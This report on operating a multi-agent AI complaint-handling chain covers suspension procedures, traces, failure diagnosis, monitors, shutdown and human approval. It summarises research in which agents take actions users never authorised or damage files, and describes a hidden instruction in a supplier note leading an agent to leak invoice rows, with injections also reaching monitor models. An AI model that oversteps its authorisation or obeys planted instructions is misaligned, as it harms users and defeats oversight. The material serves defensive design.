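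The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to start, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise there would be a gap in the person's legal protection, because the agency would claim it had decided nothing and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

Suppose the marketplace buys fraud scores from an outside company, and its staff suspend 98 of every 100 sellers who score above 0.9. The staff formally make the final decision, but they seem to draw strongly on the score, so the scoring company may be making decisions under Article 22. The court set no percentage as a threshold, and the facts of each case would matter. If the marketplace calculated the score itself, there would be no third party, and the issue would be whether its own staff had made a real decision.

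Because of the ruling, the marketplace's contract with its supplier should also require the facts behind each score. A score without reasons is of little use to a reviewer who has to explain the suspension under Article 17.

### A procedure for suspension and recovery

The marketplace could use this procedure for suspensions:

1. **Restrict first.** Code holds the seller's payouts and blocks new sales, but lets the seller send parcels for existing orders. The restriction lasts 24 hours. If the alleged harm is serious and immediate, such as threats or dangerous goods, code closes the account at once and puts it at the front of the review queue.
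2. **Give the reason.** The seller receives the rule, the evidence, the role of automation and the deadline. If naming the buyer would expose them to retaliation, the message leaves out the name but still describes the alleged facts.
3. **Keep the records available.** The seller can download orders, invoices and messages, and can still see the decision and the appeal form after losing the account. Users complained to the Oversight Board that they couldn't download their content.
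4. **Have someone independent decide.** A person who played no part in the first decision reads the evidence and the seller's reply, then the model's recommendation. If nobody has decided after 24 hours, ordinary restrictions end.
5. **Undo everything.** A reversal also removes strikes, linked suspensions and the entry in the seller notes.

If 1% of the day's 9,600 complaints lead to a proposed suspension, there are 96 cases. At 20 minutes each, they take 32 hours, or four eight-hour shifts. The 24-hour restriction still costs an honest seller up to $600 in sales, so the chain shouldn't impose it on weak evidence just because it's temporary.

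Account recovery needs a different check. In an invented example, 1,000 users ask to recover an account, and 20 of them are thieves. A loose check admits 98% of owners and half the thieves, while a strict one admits 80% of owners and 5% of thieves.

| Check | Owners refused | Thieves admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 20 | 10 |
| Strict | 196 | 1 |

The strict check keeps out nine more thieves than the looser one but refuses 176 more owners. The marketplace can avoid much of this trade-off by using the strict check and sending the people it refuses to a member of staff. Handling the 196 refused owners would take about 65 hours, at 20 minutes each.

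Before the system adds a new contact, the strict check should require confirmation through an address or phone number that was on file before any recent change. Otherwise, a thief who replaced the email address yesterday could confirm the next change today. Code in the account system should enforce this rule so that the support assistant can't make an exception.

Some owners will have lost access to all their old contact addresses. A person can check their identity using evidence that isn't public, such as details of past payouts, while the system sends warnings to all the old addresses and waits 72 hours. For a week after recovery, payouts should still go only to the previous bank account. This will annoy owners who have changed banks, but it will prevent a thief who gains access to the account from collecting the money during that week.

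## Recording, monitoring and stopping the chain

To undo a wrongful suspension, along with its strikes, linked suspensions and seller notes, the marketplace has to find everything the chain did in that case. It can do this if it keeps a trace, which is a linked record of every call, handoff and action in one run of a chain.

### What a usable trace holds

A usable trace includes the same identifier in every call's entry. Each entry also records which agent instance (one running copy of an agent) acted, whom it acted for, the authority it used, its input, its output, and any action it took, with the result. If the marketplace runs ten copies of its investigation model and an update reaches only nine, the name "investigation model" won't identify the copy that missed the update.

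Here is an invented trace for the broken lamp. Its identifier is `90417`, and every step acts for the marketplace in response to a complaint by buyer `2206`.

| Time | Who acted | Authority | Input | Output or action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:07 | `intake-3` | Read this complaint | Buyer's message and photo | Case record: lamp arrived broken |
| 14:02:19 | `investigation-7` | Read the order, courier and seller records | Case record | Form: delivered, damage visible, no reply from seller |
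| 14:02:26 | `decision-2` | None outside this case | Form | Refund $38 |
| 14:02:27 | Refund check (ordinary code) | Issue refund permits | Order database: price $38, no earlier refund | Permit `P61`: order 48213, once, up to $38, for ten minutes |
| 14:02:29 | `execution-5` | Permit `P61` | Decision and permit | Refund request `R1` for $38. Result: timed out |
| 14:02:41 | `execution-5` | Permit `P61` | Timeout error | Refund request `R1` again. Result: already paid, receipt 3304 |

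The last two rows show two attempts at the same refund, both with the same request number. The first attempt paid the buyer, but the confirmation never arrived. The shared number let the refund program recognise the second attempt as a repeat, so it didn't pay another $38.

The table shortens the inputs, but the stored trace should keep them in full. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and asked language models to find the step that caused each failure. With full traces, their best method for reading a finished trace found the right step 30% of the time. This fell to 19% without the agents' inputs, and to 17% when the details of the system's setup were also removed. In an older collection of 184 failures that recorded only outputs, they judged that developers couldn't reliably find the cause of at least 21%.

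The set-up details include each agent's standing instructions, which may contain the fault. In a test case from *TRACE* (2026), an agent's instruction file for paying suppliers allows the ordinary payment route for invoices under $50,000, although the current policy sets the limit at $25,000. A $45,000 invoice therefore skips the procurement review, and two later steps ignore data fields showing that the review is required and still pending. If the trace doesn't record which version of the file the agent read, an investigator may blame the model for following its instructions.

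Tracing software often saves only a sample of runs to reduce storage, but the marketplace needs to keep the trace of every run that ends in a consequential action. It should remove passwords and card numbers from these traces, then store them where agents can add entries but can't edit or delete them.

### Shared standards for traces and agent identity

The identifier that links the entries is the most settled part of the log. Trace Context, a finished standard from the web standards body W3C, defines how one program passes a trace identifier to the next. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, makes widely used software for producing and collecting traces. Its naming scheme for AI calls and agent steps was still under development in early 2026, so logs from two vendors may use different names for the same field.

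A trace identifier shows that two entries belong together, but it doesn't prove who made them. To prove that, the marketplace needs to give each agent its own credential instead of having them share `complaints-service`. OAuth Token Exchange, a standard published in 2020 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), helps by letting a token name both the user and the software acting for that user. The token can also list earlier programs in the chain. That list can help an investigator afterwards, but it doesn't restrict what the chain can do, because the standard bars the receiving program from using it to decide access.

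Other IETF work was still in draft in early 2026, including a proposal for "transaction tokens", which would carry the details of the original request unchanged through a company's internal services. In the marketplace, this would stop a model from changing the buyer or the order number unnoticed. Several other drafts deal with AI agents. Anyone can submit an IETF draft, so the existence of one is weak evidence that companies will use it.

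*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked tokens. One identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and a delegation token records what the user has allowed the agent to do. The design extends login standards that many websites already use, but it is a research proposal. The US standards agency NIST published a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of AI agents in February 2026. A concept paper invites comments on a possible project, so a vendor can't claim to comply with it. In August, Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other controls depend on.

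An operator can use the finished standards now and keep anything based on a draft easy to replace. None of these standards lets the marketplace see what happens inside another company's agent. If a buyer's assistant sends the complaint, the trace can include the assistant's signed request, but not the web page that led the assistant to complain.

### Why a full log may not show the cause

Reading a trace takes a long time. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts examined 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, looking in each for the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. At that pace, diagnosing the marketplace's hypothetical 745 wrong cases a day would take about 340 hours.

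Zhang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could identify the agent and step that caused a failure. It named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once, and the right step in only 14.2% when it read the log one step at a time. No single method achieved both figures. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, it almost never named the right step.

Newer models do better. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 126 of the shorter runs from the same collection, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 found the decisive step in 45% to 50% of them.

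A more elaborate method, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), first maps which steps used the results of which earlier steps. A model then marks the suspicious steps, traces the source and effects of each problem, and judges which correction would have saved the run. In one failed run, an agent retrieved a table of films, a second agent overlooked one film in it, and the final answer was five instead of six. DeFA followed the links backwards and placed the error at the second agent, since the table was complete.

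| Test | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best figures for GPT-4o | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, outputs only | 220 | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full traces | 220 | 66% | 30% |
| Zhao and colleagues, two recent models | 126 | Not reported | 45–50% |
| Deng and colleagues, natural failures | 184 | 69–72% | 49–53% |
| Deng and colleagues, planted errors | 300 | 75–85% | 76–80% |

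The rows use different models and different runs, so they don't measure progress precisely. In every row that gives both figures for mistakes the agents made by themselves, finding the agent was easier than finding the step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the same pattern for every method it compared. For planted errors, the two scores are close, and with one of its three models DeFA found the step slightly more often than the agent.

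DeFA's advantage is much smaller if an answer one step away from the correct one also counts. On the natural failures, the same models found the exact step only 15% to 18% of the time when they read the log once, about 34 points below DeFA. When answers one step away are included, the single reading reaches 46% to 47% and DeFA 55% to 57%, a lead of about 10 points. A near miss is good enough for a developer who will read the surrounding steps anyway, but it is less useful in the marketplace, where the neighbouring step usually belongs to a different model.

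#### Planted errors are easier to find

The 76% to 80% in the last row comes from Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), its creators inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept those that failed as a result. The cause of each failure is therefore reliably known, but inserted errors can leave traces that real mistakes wouldn't.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found such marks in two of the agent systems in the collection. A simple program that scored the words of each step in isolation picked out the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs. In one of those systems, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the error. Models trained on these examples scored nearly 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error, while models without that training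 lost at most 9.

DeFA uses models without that training, so these marks don't necessarily explain its score. But a single reading also scored far higher on Who&When Pro (68% to 72%) than on natural failures (15% to 18%). Operators choosing a diagnostic tool should therefore test it on real failures from their own systems, because a tool that scores 80% on planted errors in a vendor's tests may score closer to 50% on real ones.

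#### When several steps caused the harm together

Sometimes a wrong decision has no single cause. Suppose the marketplace's code proposes a suspension when a seller's risk score reaches 100. A note about copied photos adds 40 points, several late parcels add 35, and a new bank account adds 30. The total is 105, and the chain suspends an honest seller. Without any one of the three signals, the score would have stayed below 100. Each signal was accurate, and each step that recorded one worked correctly. The rule that turned the signals into a suspension is a better place to look for the fault, but the trace shows it only as a line of arithmetic.

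An investigator may also wrongly rule out two mistakes as causes if either alone would have caused the suspension, because correcting only one and replaying the rest unchanged gives the same result.

Researchers use different rules for assigning blame. Suppose the investigation model misreads a courier record, and a checker meant to catch such errors misses the mistake. Zhang and colleagues would blame the investigation model because it made the earliest decisive mistake. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker because the case was still recoverable until the checker failed. The marketplace needs to fix both the investigation model and the checker.

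*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts marked every step they considered a cause of failure in 289 runs. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. The paper argues that benchmarks with one correct answer make models look worse than they are, since some "wrong" answers are reasonable. It suggests ranking steps by how many experts blame them and starting repairs with those that everyone blames.

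The marketplace can treat a model's diagnosis as a shortlist and test it by replaying the case with the action programs disconnected. In Chen and colleagues' tests, replaying candidate steps raised accuracy only from 30% to 33%. Counting diagnoses over many failures may be more informative. GPT-4o was often wrong about individual runs, but in the one system where Zhang and colleagues checked, it correctly identified the agent that failed most often. The marketplace could use these counts to decide which of its four models to test first.

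### Detecting a fault while the chain runs

A diagnosis comes after the failure, so to limit the damage the marketplace also needs an alarm that goes off while the chain is still working.

#### Fixed rules and counts

A fixed rule checks each action against a known limit, such as one refund per order. It works immediately and raises no false alarms if its data is right, but it misses faults that nobody anticipated.

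A statistical alarm compares current activity with normal activity. Suppose the marketplace normally pays 200 refunds an hour and a faulty update adds 40 wrong ones (invented figures). If refunds arrive independently, the normal hourly count typically varies by about 14, the square root of 200. An alarm set three times that far above the average goes off at 243 refunds. With the fault, the average is only 240, so the alarm doesn't go off in more than half the hours.

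Counting by reason works much better. Suppose all 40 wrong refunds carry the reason "item missing from parcel", which normally appears five times an hour, and the marketplace sets an alarm for seven or more such refunds in 15 minutes. Without the fault, the alarm would go off by chance about once a month. With the fault, it would go off in the first full 15 minutes about 93% of the time. However, 50 such alarms would together give one or two false alerts a day, and more if refunds come in bursts after a holiday.

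#### Models that read the trace

A language model can look for faults that no rule or count covers, such as a refund whose stated reason doesn't match the buyer's message. But it may share the errors of the models it monitors, and because the trace contains the buyer's and seller's words, a prompt injection can reach the monitoring model. Reid and colleagues also warn that messages between agents may drift into forms that people can't follow. An operator that relies on a model to explain those messages would have no easy way to check the explanation.

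#### Following influence between agents

Some methods ignore whether a message looks suspicious and watch how strongly the agents affect each other. Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026), in *CASPIAN*, designed one to detect attacks that spread from agent to agent. CASPIAN works in four stages:

1. After each turn, it estimates how well one agent's activity predicts another's behaviour, beyond what the second agent's own history predicts. It does this separately for messages, shared memory, tools and execution.
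2. It combines the estimates into a table of influence and calculates the table's two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂. These measure the strength of the two main patterns in which influence spreads.
3. It starts watching closely when overall influence grows, the main pattern strengthens and the gap 1 − λ₂/λ₁ shrinks. A shrinking gap suggests that separate patterns are merging and reinforcing each other.
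4. It raises an alarm at once if the structure also changes abruptly or influence spreads across several channels, provided that a strong enough path connects the agents. Otherwise, it waits for 1 ÷ gap turns, rounded up, to see whether the pattern lasts. With a gap of 0.25, it waits four turns.

Venkatesh and colleagues compared CASPIAN with other methods on attacks in two agent frameworks, AutoGen and LLM Debate. The first column of results gives the share of attacks each method detected when set to raise false alarms on 5% of harmless runs.

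| Method | Attacks detected | Detected within five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical alarm for unusual wording | 9–13% | 5–8% |
| Filter that checks for malicious instructions (PromptArmor) | 30–36% | 21–25% |
| Language model reading the last ten turns | 58–61% | 40–44% |
| Language model reading the finished trace | 69–71% | Not possible |
| Older graph method (BlindGuard) | 61–65% | 47–52% |
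| CASPIAN | 84–87% | 75–79% |

In a wider set of tests, CASPIAN confirmed attacks an average of 1.5 to 2.7 turns after the first signs that they were spreading.

The researchers didn't use live systems, but ran 727 prepared scenarios in each of four frameworks, which produced 2,908 traces. Only 169 scenarios were harmless, so a 5% false alarm rate means about eight false alarms per framework, too few to measure the rate precisely. They also didn't test attackers who knew about CASPIAN and tried to avoid it.

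The marketplace would struggle to use even these good results. Suppose ten of its 9,600 daily cases are attacks. At the better of its two rates, CASPIAN would detect about nine of them and raise about 480 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. Checking every alarm at three minutes each would take about 24 hours of staff time. The marketplace's chain is also only four models long, so an alarm five turns after an injection would probably come after the payment. CASPIAN suits groups of agents that exchange messages for much longer.

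#### Predicting ordinary failures

Ordinary mistakes may be harder to spot early than attacks. Zhao and colleagues tested whether software could predict failure from the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a recorded run. They scored each method by how often it ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one, where 0.5 is chance, and set 0.70 as the minimum for a useful warning. On 660 runs of tau-bench, which simulates customer service with tools, no method reached 0.70 at any of these points, or even with the whole run.

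On a set of coding tasks, several methods reached the threshold early. But a simple measure of the run's size scored 0.79 after a quarter of the run, and adding details of how the steps depended on each other barely improved that score. Failed runs on these tasks tended to be shorter, which may not be true elsewhere. For customer complaints, the marketplace would do better to rely on counts across many cases than on a prediction for each one.

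### What a delay costs

Suppose each of the 40 wrong refunds an hour is for $80. The fault then costs 40 × $80 = $3,200 an hour.

| Time until refunds stop | Wrong refunds | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 | $800 |
| 1 hour | 40 | $3,200 |
| 4 hours | 160 | $12,800 |
| 12 hours | 480 | $38,400 |

The marketplace keeps losing money after the alarm, until the wrong refunds stop. If the alarm takes 15 minutes, the person on call needs another 20 to understand it, and the shutdown takes 10, the loss is $2,400. A faster detector can prevent at most $800 of that. The marketplace could save more by letting code stop the refunds as soon as the alarm goes off.

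Wrongly suspended sellers keep losing money after the chain has stopped. Suppose a fault suspends four sellers an hour for 12 hours, and each loses $600 a day, or $25 an hour. By the time someone stops the chain, 48 sellers have lost a total of about $7,200. They then lose another $1,200 every hour until the marketplace restores their accounts, so it needs to be able to list all 48 quickly from its trace.

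### Knight Capital

Being slow to stop an automated system can be expensive, as the trading firm Knight Capital found long before companies used language models. On 1 August 2012, its software for routing share orders malfunctioned for about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the malfunction in an October 2013 order that fined the firm $12 million.

Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight routing servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg, which was still on the eighth server. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but Knight had moved the code that counted the shares years earlier and never retested the function. When customers' orders arrived, the server kept sending orders without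 a limit.

While handling 212 small customer orders, the software made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million, roughly $10 million per minute of the malfunction.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. The firm hadn't designed those messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unexpected trades collected, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. Staff could see the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but this kind of monitoring depended on someone noticing the positions and understanding them.

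Knight's staff first tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the problem worse, because incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident and tried to diagnose the fault while the system was still trading.

The Knight case is good evidence about shutdowns, but not about how often language models fail, because Knight's software was ordinary code. The marketplace could make the same mistake by restoring an old prompt that expects the investigation model to supply a different form. It should stop the refunds before looking for the cause.

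### Stopping the chain

Like spending limits, the controls for stopping the chain belong in the programs that carry out the actions, because a model can fail to follow an instruction to stop.

#### Caps and automatic halts

How well an hourly refund cap works depends on what happens after the chain reaches it. Suppose normal refunds total $8,000 an hour, the cap is $10,000, and the fault raises the total to $11,200. The chain reaches the cap after about 54 minutes, when it has paid about $2,860 in wrong refunds. If the cap resets every hour, the marketplace loses that amount each hour, or about $34,300 in 12 hours, which is only slightly less than the $38,400 it would lose with no cap. If refunds stay blocked until a person reopens them, the loss stops at about $2,860.

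A separate cap for each refund reason would stop the faulty chain sooner, without affecting buyers with other complaints. If refunds for "item missing from parcel" normally total $400 an hour and are capped at $1,000, the faulty chain would reach the cap in about 17 minutes, after paying about $890 in wrong refunds.

An automatic halt can also respond to signs other than volume, such as a rise in reversed decisions or a model version that nobody approved. Attackers may try to trigger the halt. For example, a seller who wants to block refunds could file enough false complaints to reach the cap. Limiting each halt to one reason, seller or type of action reduces what such an attack can achieve.

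#### Delayed execution

The marketplace could also hold every approved refund for 30 minutes before sending it. If the alarm goes off after 15 minutes and cancels everything in the queue, no wrong refund is sent. The hold also gives a language model time to read the finished trace, a check that counted as too late for an early warning in the tests of CASPIAN. Buyers would hardly notice the delay, because a card refund usually takes days to appear.

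When waiting would cause harm, as with a listing for a dangerous lamp, a temporary hold can start immediately, and only permanent removal has to wait.

#### Withdrawing credentials

If someone has taken control of an agent, the marketplace needs to stop the program and withdraw the agent's access. The withdrawal may not take effect immediately, because a program that receives a signed token can often check the signature without contacting the issuer to confirm that the token is still valid. A withdrawn token may therefore work until it expires, which is at most ten minutes for the permit in the lamp trace but could be 30 days for a longer-lasting token.

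If all four models still shared `complaints-service`, withdrawing that account would also stop staff from using the investigation model to find the affected buyers. With separate identities, the marketplace can block the execution model while the others continue to read records.

#### Stopping sub-agents

A stopped orchestrator can leave behind sub-agents that run on other machines, hold their own tokens, or have scheduled a job for tomorrow morning. A shutdown can reach them in this order:

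1. The action programs refuse all new requests with the affected trace identifier.
2. The software that starts agents refuses to create any more for that run.
3. The marketplace stops the orchestrator and every agent on the run's list of descendants, and withdraws their credentials.
4. It cancels queued messages, retries and scheduled jobs.
5. It checks the trace for any activity after the shutdown.

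The marketplace has to block new sub-agents before it stops the existing ones, because otherwise a sub-agent could start another during the shutdown. The list of descendants may also be incomplete, so each sub-agent's permission should expire unless a central program renews it, perhaps once a minute. An unlisted agent then loses its access within a minute of the shutdown.

The marketplace can refuse requests from another company's agent and alert that company, but it can't shut the agent down. The contract between the two companies should name a contact who can act at night.

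Staff should practise the whole procedure with a harmless test run. The most useful measurement is the time between the decision to stop and the last action any agent takes.

#### Half-finished work

A shutdown interrupts cases in the middle, and switching everything back on may repeat some actions and lose others.

| State when the chain stops | What the marketplace should do |
|---|---|
| No action sent | Keep the case and its trace, and pass it to staff |
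| Refund sent, but no confirmation | Look up the request number with the payment provider before trying again |
| Buyer refunded, but listing not yet removed | Keep the refund, and have a person decide on the removal |
| Seller suspended, but no notice sent | Send the reasons at once or lift the suspension |

In the second case, retrying without checking whether the payment went through risks a double refund, but assuming that it did may leave the buyer with no refund.

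Before restarting, the marketplace should run its set of old complaints with known answers through the repaired chain. It should also expire all permits issued before the shutdown and recheck each waiting action, because staff may have refunded a buyer in the meantime.

The marketplace also needs a plan for the complaints that build up during a shutdown. If 400 arrive an hour, a two-hour shutdown leaves 800 waiting, and releasing them all at once could exceed the caps and halt the chain again. If the marketplace instead processes 500 an hour while new complaints arrive at the same rate as before, it clears the backlog in eight hours.

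## Deciding where a person must approve

A shutdown limits the damage after a fault has begun. A human checkpoint, where the chain waits for a person to approve, change or reject an action, can prevent the damage, but only if that person notices what is wrong. The marketplace can't have people carefully review all 9,600 cases a day, so it has to choose which ones they review.

### Five kinds of review

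| Kind of review | What it can prevent | What it misses or only discovers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Any wrong action that the reviewer recognises | Harm that no single action reveals, and errors that a tired reviewer approves |
| Approval above a threshold | Wrong actions above the threshold | Everything below the threshold goes ahead |
| Approval of a plan | A bad approach, before the chain starts on it | Departures from the plan, and facts that emerge later |
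| Review of a random sample | Errors in the sampled cases, if the review comes before the action | It shows how common errors are in the other cases, but stops none of them |
| Review after the fact | Repeats of the same error | The action has already happened, so the reviewer can only undo what is reversible |

Having a person approve every action may not prevent harm that comes from several actions combined. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is allowed, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so someone who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

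A threshold can be based on risk instead of an amount of money. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. It first blocks forbidden actions, then lets low-risk ones through, and sends the rest to a person for approval. If the threshold is an amount, code should compare it with the buyer's total claims for the month. Otherwise a fraudster can avoid a $100 threshold by making three $90 claims.

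Approving a plan suits a large job with one justification. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a lamp and the chain proposes removing all 300 listings for it. A person can check the recall notice and a dozen of the listings, then approve the removal once instead of 300 times. Code must then limit the chain to those 300 listings, or the approval will cover whatever the chain decides to remove next. (An open AP2 mandate is a similar kind of approval for a purchase.)

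### Refunds, removals and suspensions

Whether a review is worth its cost depends on the loss it can prevent. Suppose a reviewer costs $30 an hour and catches three-quarters of wrong actions (both figures are invented). A five-minute review of a $38 refund costs $2.50, so reviewing such refunds is worthwhile only if more than about 9% of them are wrong. A twenty-minute review of a suspension costs $10. If a wrongful suspension costs the seller $1,800, the review is worthwhile even if only 1% of suspensions are wrong.

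That calculation leaves out delays and the correct actions that reviewers reject. It also includes the seller's loss as if it were the marketplace's own. A company that counted only its own losses could conclude that reviewing suspensions isn't worth $10.

| Action | Before it takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refund | Code checks the limits | Staff review a random sample |
| Large or unusual refund | A person approves it | Staff check disputed cases |
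| Removal for suspected danger | Code hides the listing at once, and a person decides within four hours | Staff check appeals |
| Removal for a misleading photo | A person approves it if a model rates the case as doubtful | Staff check appeals and a random sample |
| Suspension | A person decides within 24 hours, during a temporary restriction | Someone new decides any appeal |

### How many reviewers the marketplace needs

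A reviewer who spends five minutes on each case and six hours a day reviewing can handle 72 cases a day. The earlier estimate of three minutes a case left less time to open the evidence and assumed that reviewers worked on cases for their whole shift. Reviewing all 9,600 cases in a day would take 134 people, while reviewing only the riskiest 3%, or 288 cases, would take four.

Four reviewers is a minimum, because it leaves them no spare time. The marketplace operates every day, so keeping four on duty takes 28 shifts a week, which requires at least six employees working five days each.

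The five-minute average is too short for suspensions, which take 20 minutes each to review. The 288 cases include the day's 96 proposed suspensions, which take 32 hours. The other 192 cases take 16 hours at five minutes each. Reviewing the same 3% therefore requires eight people working six hours each.

| What people review | Cases a day | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, at five minutes each | 9,600 | 134 |
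| The riskiest 3%, at five minutes each | 288 | 4 |
| The riskiest 3%, with 20 minutes for suspensions | 288 | 8 |
| The same cases, plus a random sample of 144 | 432 | 10 |

### When the model picks the wrong cases

Code can send every suspension to a person because the requested action identifies the case. Picking the 192 riskiest refunds and removals takes more judgement, so the marketplace uses a model. Suppose 100 refunds and removals a day would do serious harm, and the model picks 80 of them for review. If the reviewers catch 60, the other 40 go through, 20 because reviewers approved them by mistake and 20 because the model didn't pick them. Better reviewers could reduce only the first 20.

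Missing one harmful case in five is pessimistic but plausible. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that decides which actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, are too dangerous to run. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Hossain and colleagues' monitor missed 10.8% of 120 violations.

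The cases the model misses never enter the reviewers' queue, but staff can find some of them by checking a random sample of the other 9,312 cases. With 144 sampled cases a day, they would find one of the 20 harmful ones about every three days. If they found nine in a month, the marketplace could estimate that the model misses between 9 and 37 a day. The estimate is imprecise, but the nine cases might share a cause, such as a type of complaint that the model always rates as safe.

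If staff check 300 cases and find no harm, the true rate of harm could still be about 1%, or 93 cases a day. The sample also has to be random, because if the model that decided the cases also chose the sample, it could leave out the ones it misjudged. Staff can review most sampled refunds the next day, because the purpose is to measure errors, not to stop each one.

### Evidence that approval becomes routine

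Expertise doesn't reliably protect reviewers from automation bias. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms. Twelve of the 40 cases came with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% of those cases correctly, down from 79.7%, and very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% correctly, down from 82.3%.

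Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) compared advice labelled as human with advice labelled as AI. Education experts reviewed identical student work alongside a deliberately wrong score. When the score was too harsh, their revised marks were 22% further from the fair mark if the score was labelled as AI rather than human. When it was too lenient, the label made no measurable difference. A wrongful suspension resembles the harsh score, so showing reviewers the model's verdict first may be particularly risky in suspension decisions.

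Making corrections easy may help more than paying people to be careful. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 participants used AI suggestions to extract greenhouse gas figures from company reports. They corrected the AI less often when a correction took extra effort, and common performance incentives didn't affect their results.

A *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Three of the nine also did this, and they found much weaker bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and recorded automation bias rates of 9% or less in both groups. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may have reduced the bias.

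The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of the bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. The marketplace therefore has to measure its own rate instead of copying one from these studies.

#### What AI developers report

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That doesn't prove users are careless, because if 97% of the requests were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve the same share.

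Anthropic's controlled test is more informative. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

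The testers refused only six commands that the automated check would have allowed, so adding their review to the check would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. But they were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and Anthropic used the results to justify a change to its own product. People who reach 50 requests may also differ from those who finish sooner, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline.

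Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the test because users weren't randomly assigned to these modes and a model graded the harm.

People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. That share rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

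Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That can work for code, where a developer can usually restore an earlier version. It works poorly for refunds, because a person who steps in after the money has been sent is too late to stop the payment.

Some users give up on approvals because there are too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, actions had gone through automatically, and in 31 the request hadn't made the effect on the files clear. (Some reports fell into both groups.)

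### Whether fewer approvals work better

Several AI companies want to ask people for approval less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to reviewers. Perplexity and Anthropic named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

Turan (2026) uses a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* to show how asking a person to approve fewer actions could improve safety. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a fixed number of cases. Each case beyond that makes the reviewer two percentage points less reliable, until reliability reaches 20%. With that limit set at 50 cases, 39% of the dangerous actions got through when all 125 test actions went to the reviewer, compared with 22% when only 72% of the test actions did.

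The simulation assumes that reviewers tire, so it can't show how much real reviewers tire. The simulated advantage also depends on a selector that mostly exempts safe actions from review. If the selector were no better than chance, some of the time saved would come from not reviewing dangerous actions.

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, according to Anthropic. This suggests that they read plans more closely. But someone may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't show that users would spot a dangerous plan.

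*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports less encouraging results from an experiment in which 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

| Method | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
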